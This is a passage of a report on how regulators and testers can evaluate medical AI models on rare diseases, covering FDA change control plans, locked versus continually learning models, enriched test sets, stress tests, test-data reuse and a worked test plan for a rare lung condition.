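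Evidence on how devices affect patients' health is even scarcer. Lunde (2026) examined 1,357 AI devices that FDA had cleared or approved by December 2025. Only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. Most of the studies were observational, with small groups of similar patients and few subgroup analyses. With so little evidence about patients in general, a comparison of locked and continually learning devices on rare diseases is a long way off.

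Automated insulin pumps are the closest thing to continual learning in everyday medical use. The iLet pump, which the FDA cleared in 2023, needs only the user's body weight to start, and its software then adapts the doses to that person's glucose readings. A person with unusual insulin needs can benefit because a sensor supplies a new reading every few minutes, so the software soon has plenty of data on that patient.

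Diagnosing a rare disease offers no such feedback. The pump also adjusts treatment only for its own user and does not learn to recognise a condition in someone else. Its success is little evidence of whether a diagnostic model could learn a rare disease while in use.

### How change control plans work

A maker normally needs to file a new submission with FDA before changing an authorised device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker get permission for specified changes in advance. Under FDA's guidance, the plan describes the changes, sets out how the maker will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks.

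The maker of the chest X-ray model, for example, might plan to retrain it once a year on films from new hospitals. The plan would state where the films will come from, who will label them, which test set will be used, and what results the new version must achieve on it. If the new version meets those requirements, the maker can release it without another submission. If it fails, or if the maker wants to add a disease the plan does not mention, the permission does not apply.

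This kind of plan suits a versioned model well. The guidance also allows for automatic changes, so a continually learning model could in principle have a plan too. The manufacturer would have to describe in advance how the model may change and build in checks that work without a person reviewing each update.

For patients with rare diseases, the most important part of the plan is the list of results an update must achieve. If the list covers only overall sensitivity, an update that no longer detects a rare disease can still pass under the procedure FDA authorised. A separate requirement for rare cases could prevent this, but the maker would first have to collect enough of these cases to test for it.

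A plan is also little help with an unforeseen disease. In 2019, no maker could have listed COVID-19 among its planned changes. A plan could have covered retraining on recent films, which might have improved detection of pneumonia in general, but adding COVID-19 to the model's diagnoses would probably have required a new submission.

### The dispute over locking

In *Algorithms on regulatory lockdown in medicine* (2019), Babic, Gerke and colleagues described a dilemma for regulators that they called the "update problem". If a regulator authorises only locked models, patients miss out on improvements that new data could bring. If the regulator allows a model to change, the evidence it reviewed may no longer apply to the device. They argued that regulators should put more effort into continuously monitoring risks and less into planning for future changes.

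The sepsis model supports part of their argument. Locking kept the first version unchanged but did not make it accurate at new hospitals, and many organisations kept using it after a better version existed. Schinkel and colleagues add that rules for trials and certification often require a static model, which prevents researchers from testing continual learning in practice. Evidence for continual learning is scarce partly because of these rules, so the scarcity should not count heavily against the idea.

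Hatherley and Sparrow argue that models which change over time and differ between hospitals create problems for quality of care, informed consent and equity. Better accuracy would not fully solve these problems. A doctor who has learned when to distrust a model may find that its weaknesses have changed. A patient can't easily give informed consent to software whose current error rate nobody knows. And as copies of a model diverge, they may serve patients at referral centres better than patients at local hospitals.

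With a locked model, unlike one that keeps learning, a hospital can rely on what it knows of the model's weaknesses until its patients or equipment change. Defenders of continual learning can reply that locked models also work better for some patients than for others. The second sepsis model worked better at some hospitals than at others even though each copy was fixed during use, and doctors' performance varies too.

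FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative devices covers monitoring after release and competency testing, which would assess a model's abilities somewhat as an exam assesses a doctor's. Both could miss rare diseases. A competency test with cases drawn at random from ordinary practice would seldom include a condition that affects one patient in 20,000, so examiners would have to add such cases deliberately.

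Monitoring also needs confirmed cases. Suppose a model's sensitivity for that condition falls from 80% to 40%. A monitor who raises an alarm when the model detects five or fewer of ten confirmed cases has an 83% chance of noticing the fall, and a 3% chance of a false alarm if sensitivity is still 80%. Twenty hospitals using the same version of the model could pool their patients and collect the ten cases within weeks instead of years. If each hospital's copy had learned from its own patients, they could not simply pool their results.

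## How to test a model on uncommon clinical situations

### How many cases a claim needs

Suppose a company tests its chest X-ray model on 60 films of the rare lung condition and the model flags all 60. Its true miss rate could still be a few per cent, because a model with that miss rate can flag all 60 by luck. If a model misses none of *n* cases, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 3/*n*. The 3 comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, where p is the miss rate. For 60 cases the bound is 5%. For ten cases the exact formula gives 26%, so flagging all ten is weak evidence that the model rarely misses the condition.

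A single miss among the 60 cases raises the bound to 7.7%, and the company would then need about 93 cases in total, with no further misses, to bring it back to 5%. A good model can easily fail such a test. If its true miss rate is 2%, it has only a 30% chance of flagging all 60.

The condition shows on one film in 20,000, so finding 60 cases would require about 1.2 million consecutive films. That would take one hospital 24 years and 20 hospitals more than a year. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), a guidance document on testing how clinicians perform with detection software, notes that a trial in ordinary practice may be impractical when a disease is very rare. It accepts a collection of past cases *enriched* with diseased patients as a possible substitute.

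Under the same guidance, a company should include enough cases from important subgroups to estimate performance in each. But it needs enough for statistical significance only if it makes a specific claim about a subgroup, so a company that claims nothing about the lung condition has little regulatory reason to find 60 cases of it.

### What enriched collections distort

Rare cases are easiest to find at referral centres, where patients often arrive with advanced disease. A model may do well on these patients' X-rays and still miss the condition in its early stages at a general hospital. Published case reports have a similar bias, because doctors tend to publish their clearest images. If all the rare X-rays come from a lung centre and all the ordinary ones from general hospitals, a model can score well by recognising the lung centre's X-ray machine. The tester can prevent this by taking ordinary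 X-rays from the same centre and machines.

Enrichment also changes how common the disease is in the test set. Suppose the set has 60 films of the condition and 600 others, and the model flags 54 of the 60 and 30 of the 600. Then 64% of its flags are correct. In ordinary practice, with the same sensitivity and specificity, only about one flag in 1,100 would be correct. Radiologists may also start looking for a disease they normally see once in a career if one film in 11 shows it.

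FDA's *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* (2022) covers tests of the software alone. It lets makers add cases that clinicians find hard, such as small polyps in a test of software that looks for polyps of all sizes. FDA advises against choosing cases by how the device performed on them, because that would bias the result. It suggests reporting two results, one for an enriched collection and one for consecutive patients at each site. For a rare disease, makers can measure sensitivity on the enriched collection and the false-alarm rate on the consecutive patients.

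### Other hospitals, later patients and new scanners

*External validation* tests a model on data from a different setting than its training data. The settings can differ in several ways, and testing for each kind of difference has its own weakness.

| What differs | What the test can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Reliance on local habits, such as how one hospital positions patients | Patients, machines and labelling may all differ at once, which hides the cause of a drop |
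| Time | Effects of new treatments, practices or diseases | Recent patients with rare diseases may not have a confirmed diagnosis yet |
| Device | Sensitivity to contrast, noise and image processing | The new machine may serve sicker patients, as portable X-ray machines often do |
| Population | Weakness in, for example, children or another country's patients | A different mix of diseases can move the average even if performance on each disease is unchanged |

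Testing a model on independent data can expose large gaps. RareSeek, one of the language models in the review by Nguyen and colleagues, ranked the correct disease first in 68.4% of cases from the institution whose data it was fine-tuned on, but in only 39.2% of cases from the independent RareBench. The two sets contain different diseases, so the change of setting explains only part of the drop. Many researchers do not test on independent data. In *A Review of Machine Learning Approaches to Eye Disease Detection*, Oladele, Alimi and Olugbara (2026) describe models that reached about 99% accuracy on retinal scans from a single source but were not tested on any other collection. They consider screening for diabetic eye disease close to ready for clinical use, but detection of rare eye diseases and use across different devices still at the research stage.

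External validation tests for distribution shift, but a good result is almost no evidence of how a model performs on a rare disease unless someone has added cases of that disease. Even with added cases, there may be few in each subgroup. If 60 cases are split evenly among three makes of X-ray machine, each make has only 20, and a model that misses none of those 20 has been shown, with 95% confidence, only to have a miss rate below 14% on that make.

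### Withholding a disease from training

A developer can find out how a model handles an unseen condition by removing every film of one disease from the training set, training the model, and testing it on the removed films. The developer has to decide in advance what counts as success. For a classifier with a fixed list of diagnoses, success could mean giving a high score for a general abnormality or declining to give a diagnosis.

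Removing every case of a disease from the training data is difficult. Some patients with alveolar proteinosis may be recorded as having heart failure, and their films will stay in the training set under that label. The pretraining data may also have included the disease, as they probably did the withheld findings in the CXR-LT competition. The developer therefore has to search the pretraining data too, or use a disease that doctors first described after those data were collected.

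A variation on this design avoids the shortage of test cases. The developer takes a common disease, such as pneumonia, keeps only 10 of its films in the training set, and tests the model on 2,000 others. This imitates the rare lung condition's scarcity in training but leaves enough test films to measure sensitivity to within about two percentage points. The results will depend on which 10 films are kept and on the random seed, so the developer should repeat the experiment, varying both.

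The weakness of this test is that the result depends on which disease is the stand-in. Pneumonia may be easier to learn from 10 films than a disease that resembles heart failure, and what the model learned from other lung infections may help it recognize pneumonia. Using several stand-ins, including some that doctors often confuse with a more common disease, would give a fairer range of results. The experiment also tests the training method rather than the finished product, which was trained on all the pneumonia films.

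### Generated images

Developers can also alter the films they already have, most simply by changing the brightness, contrast or sharpness. Many models were trained on images altered in these ways, so they may perform well on them and still fail on images from a different scanner.

Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) developed a more realistic method in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*. They trained a generative model on X-rays, along with the scanner make and the patient's recorded sex, but without disease labels. The generative model encodes an X-ray as a set of numbers specific to that image. The tester then changes one attribute, such as the scanner, and the generative model rebuilds the X-ray from the same numbers. The result should show the same chest as another scanner would have recorded it.

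To check the method, the researchers trained 18 pneumonia classifiers, each on films from only one of two scanner makes. They measured how average precision changed on films from the other make, first generated and then real. Results on the generated films correctly predicted that performance would fall on one make and rise on the other. The correlation between predicted and real changes was 0.93, compared with 0.30 for the best simple alteration. When the researchers changed scanner and sex together, the correlation was 0.95 for the generated films and 0.44 for the best simple alteration.

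The 0.93 correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because nine classifiers got worse and nine got better, and a method that only separated these two groups would also produce a high correlation. Kendall's tau, which measures agreement in rank order (0 is none and 1 is perfect), was only 0.49. A method that separated the groups perfectly but ranked the classifiers within each group at random would average about 0.53. The scanner experiment is therefore good evidence that generated films can predict whether a model will get better or worse after a change, but weak evidence that they can show which of several models will handle it best.

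In mammography, the method correctly predicted whether AUC would rise or fall for 96% of combinations of model and scanner, but it underestimated some of the drops. For one scanner, its average error in predicting the change was 0.031, barely better than the 0.033 from the best simple alteration.

The generative model had trained on films from both makes of scanner and both sexes. It could not have imitated a scanner it had no films from, and Stammel and colleagues limit their conclusions to shifts that the training data represent. They also did not use it to generate signs of disease. Ten films are probably too few to teach a generative model what the lung condition looks like in general, and it might produce variations on the same 10 patients.

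The method could still help with rare diseases if the tester starts from real cases. The tester could redraw 60 films of the condition for each of four makes of scanner, then check whether a change of scanner makes the model miss the disease. The 240 images would still come from only 60 patients, so the upper bound on the miss rate would stay near 5%. A radiologist would have to confirm that the redrawn films still show the disease, because the generative model could remove a faint haze as if it were scanner noise.

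### Rewritten case descriptions

For a language model, the tester can keep the medical facts and change how the case describes them. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (Shen, Wu and Yu, 2026) tested seven models on 240 cases, each in a clean version and an altered one. The alterations added irrelevant detail, used everyday or emotional language, jumbled the order of events, changed the patient's demographic details, or had the patient contradict the clinical findings.

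Five of the seven models each got 39 of 40 right on unaltered cases that tested whether they could recognise the most urgent problem. Differences appeared when the cases were altered so that patients contradicted the evidence. The *flip rate*, the share of initially correct answers that became wrong after the alteration, was 6% for DeepSeek and 27% for GPT-5. In one case, blood tests pointed to alcohol-related liver injury, but GPT-5 dropped that diagnosis after the patient firmly denied drinking. A small Qwen model also had a flip rate of 27%, and further training on medical text raised it to 50% (14 of 28 answers).

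Testing how a model responds to a conflicting diagnosis matters for rare diseases because the patient has often already been misdiagnosed. A tester could take a description of alveolar proteinosis that the model diagnoses correctly, add that another doctor attributed the symptoms to a heart problem, and see whether the model changes its answer.

A low flip rate is not always a good sign, since a model that answers "heart failure" to everything never flips. One compressed model in the study had a flip rate of only 5% on the contradictory cases, yet did badly at extracting relevant information from cluttered descriptions. That rate could mean one reversal among 19 correct answers or two among 38, so testers should report accuracy before and after the alteration as well. (The study's measure of extraction also rewards short answers, so wordiness may explain some of the model's low score.)

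Testers also need to run the unaltered version of each case several times. If a model changes its answer in 10% of those repeat runs, a change in 12% of runs after rewording shows almost no effect of the rewording. A clinician should check each rewritten case, because removing a clue may change the correct answer.

### Leaked test cases

Testing a model on a rare disease loses its value if the model has already trained on the test cases. Garcia, Sidulova and Badano (2025), in *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare*, point out that this overlap is hard to detect because outsiders can seldom find out what a generative model trained on. They cite an experiment in which researchers altered a well-known set of programming problems, and the scores of 51 models fell by an average of 39.4%. The models may have memorised the original problems, although the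 altered ones could also have been harder.

To check whether a model is recalling a published case report, the tester changes the patient's age, occupation and other details that do not affect the diagnosis, then compares the scores on the two versions. A large drop suggests that the model was recalling the report. Unpublished cases are safer, as are cases from after the model's training data ended. A system with a search engine may still find even a recent report during the test, so the tester has to block the search or inspect its results.

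A test case can also contain its own answer. Nguyen and colleagues inspected 9,588 files from Phenopacket Store and found that they include the gene variants doctors had already identified as the cause of the disease, an average of 1.1 per patient. RareSeek named the right disease in 47.9% of cases from the variants alone. For most patients awaiting a diagnosis, nobody has yet identified the responsible variant. A chest film can also reveal the answer if it was taken after a biopsy and shows a surgical clip.

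### Testing abstention

A model that abstains can look better simply because it answers fewer cases, so its error rate means little without the share of cases it answered. The standard test plots the error rate against that share. The tester calculates the error rate on all the cases, then recalculates it while removing, step by step, the cases where the model is least confident. The error rate falls as cases are removed if the model's confidence reflects its accuracy, and stays flat if it does not.

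For rare diseases, the tester needs a separate plot. In this made-up example, the model abstains on films that look unlike its training set.

| Films | Answered | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no abstention | 2,000 | 200 | 10% |
| Ordinary, with abstention | 1,600 | 80 | 5% |
| Rare disease, no abstention | 60 | 40 | 67% |
| Rare disease, with abstention | 40 | 35 | 88% |

Abstention halves the error rate on ordinary films and lowers the combined error rate from 12% to 7%. On films of the rare disease, the model abstains on 20, 15 of which it would have read correctly, and still misreads 35 others that look ordinary. A single plot of all 2,060 films would show the overall improvement but not these failures on the rare disease.

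Zhu points out that an unusual-looking case is not always one the model is likely to get wrong. The test set should therefore include both unusual films that are easy to read, such as a mirrored chest with obvious pneumonia, and ordinary-looking films of rare diseases.

Zhu also argues that, in software that outlines organs and lesions, abstention should depend on whether a person can repair the error. The system would accept its own answer, ask the clinician a specific question, or hand over the whole case. A test of such a system must also count the questions. If a model abstains on 20% of the 50,000 films a hospital takes each year, radiologists have 10,000 extra films to check and may begin to rush.

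### Measuring a model that changes

When a maker updates both the model and its test data, the score can rise because the model improved or because the new test cases are easier. Burgon and colleagues separate these causes with three measurements. S(Mᵥ | Dᵥ) is the performance of version *v* of the model on version *v* of the test data, using AUC or any other suitable measure.

learning = S(Mᵥ | Dᵥ) − S(Mᵥ₋₁ | Dᵥ)

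potential = S(Mᵥ₋₁ | Dᵥ₋₁) − S(Mᵥ₋₁ | Dᵥ)

retention = Σ S(Mᵥ | Dᵤ) × W(v − 1 − u), summed over all earlier datasets u = 0 to v − 1

Learning is the new model's performance minus the old model's on the same new data. Potential is how much worse the old model does on the new data than on the old, which is roughly what an update could recover. The change in the headline score always equals learning minus potential. Retention is a weighted average of the new model's performance on earlier test data, with weights W that shrink with the data's age as e^(−λt) and add up to 1.

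In the researchers' toy example, performance rises from 0.6 to 0.8 after a model update in two scenarios. In the first, the old model also scores 0.8 on the new data, so learning is zero and the gain comes entirely from easier patients. In the second, the old model still scores 0.6 on the new data, so learning is 0.2 and the whole gain comes from the update.

Burgon and colleagues then simulated a series of updates using real X-rays and tested each version on 150 patients with disease and 150 without. When the population changed gradually, learning kept pace with potential, and performance and retention stayed fairly stable. When the researchers updated only the model's last layer, retention stayed stable but performance slowly declined, because learning never reached potential. In a faster sequence with three populations, both measures jumped whenever a new population arrived. The best headline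 score came at a step with low potential, which suggests that easier data accounted for much of it.

Retention is a weak safeguard for rare diseases because it gives older datasets little weight. Burgon and colleagues set λ, which controls how quickly the weights decline, to 0.5. With five earlier datasets, the weights from newest to oldest are then 43%, 26%, 16%, 10% and 6%. If the model's AUC on the oldest dataset fell from 0.90 to 0.50, retention would fall by only 0.023. With 20 earlier datasets, the oldest would receive about 0.003% of the weight.

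Missing one rare disease has an even smaller effect on retention. If missing the lung condition lowers sensitivity on the oldest of the five datasets by 0.1 percentage points, retention falls by only 0.006 points. Burgon and colleagues say that makers can adjust the weights to suit the device, but even with equal weights, the rare disease would barely affect the average. Old test data matter for common diseases too. When Wu and colleagues retrained pneumothorax models, the models improved at their new hospitals but got much worse at their original ones.

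### A permanent bank of rare cases

A maker can avoid the problem of fading weights by keeping a separate test set of rare cases, testing every version of the model on it, and reporting that result on its own. The model's developers must not see the cases, and even then the results become less reliable as the set is reused.

Suppose a maker trains ten candidate updates, each with a true sensitivity of 80% for the lung condition, and tests them all on the same 60 films. If their errors are independent, the best candidate will flag about 53 films on average, or 88%. The maker releases that candidate and reports 88%, although it is no better than the other nine. The next round of candidates starts from this one, and the reported sensitivity moves further from the true value.

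Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, measured how often such gains are false on five collections of datasets and tasks, most of them outside medicine. When every update that improved the validation score was accepted, 12.5% to 25.6% of the accepted updates brought no improvement on fresh data. Among gains of half a percentage point or less, the share was 38% to 64%. Sunaryono's alternative chooses an update on two-thirds of the data and tests it on the remaining third, rotating through all three parts, and accepts it only if a cautious estimate of the gain exceeds a set margin. This cut the share of false improvements to 1.7% or less. But the rule protects only average performance, because the 1,800 examples used for each decision would include a case of the lung condition only about one time in 11.

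Keeping the detailed results secret helps, but not enough. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022), Feng, Pennello and colleagues simulated a developer who tries 50 changes on the same 100 test cases and learns only whether each one passed. The starting model was the best possible, so every change made it worse. With an ordinary significance threshold, at least one of these changes passed in 75% of runs. By the end, the test results indicated that AUC had risen by at least 0.02, but it had fallen by an average of 0.025.

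The remedy is to make each test stricter when more tests are planned. The simplest correction allows for every possible sequence of passes and failures, which means 32,767 hypotheses for 15 updates, and it blocks many good updates. Feng and colleagues block fewer by transferring a passing update's share of the permitted error to later tests and by accounting for how similar successive versions are. In a simulation with 800 test cases and up to 15 updates, an average of two updates passed under the simple correction and 5.5 under their best method. Both are designed to keep the chance of approving any bad update within 10%.

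Other statistical tools help less with rare diseases. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) shows that neither cross-validation nor resampling prevents this kind of overfitting when the same data are used to choose a model and to run its final test. Adding random noise to the reported results can prevent it, but Feng and colleagues note that this requires very large test sets or a lot of noise.

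The FDA discourages reuse of test data but lists controls for makers who still want to reuse it. They should draw each test set at random from a larger, growing database, limit how many times they use each case, keep developers away from the data and log every access. They should also report results separately for reused and new cases. A much better score on the reused cases would suggest that the model has become tuned to them.

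Some of these controls are hard to apply to a disease with 60 known cases, because no larger database exists. FDA also advises retiring images from outdated equipment, which could remove a large part of the bank. Redrawing old films for a new scanner, as Stammel and colleagues do, might keep some of them useful.

### A test plan for the lung condition

The 20 hospitals in the running example take a million films a year, so about 250 patients with the lung condition passed through them in the last five years. Suppose doctors confirmed the diagnosis in half of them. An independent team finds these patients through biopsy records, because searching radiology reports would mainly find cases that a radiologist had already suspected. Excluding anyone whose films the company used for training leaves 120 patients. For each one, the team takes the first film after symptoms began. It puts 60 patients,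 including some from hospitals that supplied no training data, in the test bank and keeps the other 60 as a sealed reserve.

The company could have added these 120 cases to the training set, which had only 10 such cases. By holding them out, it gives up some accuracy so that it can measure how accurate the model is. New cases can go into training from now on, as long as no patient is in both the training set and the bank.

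The team writes down two pass marks before running the model. To show with 95% confidence that sensitivity is above 60%, the model must flag at least 43 of the 60 cases. It must also raise no more than 80 false flags on 20,000 consecutive recent films, a rate of 0.4%. This limit assumes, as before, that missing a case is 100 times as bad as ordering an unnecessary scan. At 80% sensitivity, the model would detect two patients a year at a hospital, which would justify about 200 unnecessary scans among the hospital's 50,000 films.

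| Test | Locked model | Versioned model |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of 60 rare cases | Once, before release | Every version, compared with the first version as well as the last |
| 20,000 consecutive films | Before release, then yearly to detect distribution shift | A fresh set for every version, with learning, potential and retention |
| Rare films redrawn for other scanners | Before release and before a hospital changes machines | The same, and again for every version |
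| Abstention on rare and ordinary films | Once, with the threshold then fixed | Every version, because confidence scores may change |
| Newly confirmed cases, about 25 a year | Added to the earlier results | Tested on the current version before any go into training |
| Sealed reserve of 60 | Kept for a disputed result | Opened when a version's result is doubtful or the bank is worn out |

Suppose the locked model flags 48 of the 60 films and raises 70 false flags. It passes, with an estimated sensitivity of 80% and a plausible range of 68% to 88%. The team then checks how many of the 12 missed films the model referred to a radiologist and how many it confidently called something else. Because the model stays the same, the team can combine cases from different years. After two years it has 110 cases, and if sensitivity is still about 80%, the plausible range narrows from 20 percentage points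 to 15. The team also looks at each year separately, in case a change in patients or equipment has lowered performance.

The versioned model starts with the same result. A year later, its second version flags 43 films, which is just enough to pass. It catches three cases that the first version missed, but misses eight that the first version caught. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this bad would occur about 11% of the time, so the team can't tell whether the model has forgotten something. It then runs both versions on the 60 films held in reserve. If the second version does clearly worse on those, the company keeps the first version in use.

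The pass mark is much better at detecting a collapse in sensitivity than a slow decline. A version whose sensitivity had fallen to 40% would have almost no chance of flagging 43 films, but one that had fallen to 70% would pass about 45% of the time, so the team compares each version with the first one. The team tells the developers only whether a version passed and limits how many candidates they may submit. If the team shows them the eight lost films so that they can fix the problem, those films can be used for training but no longer for testing.
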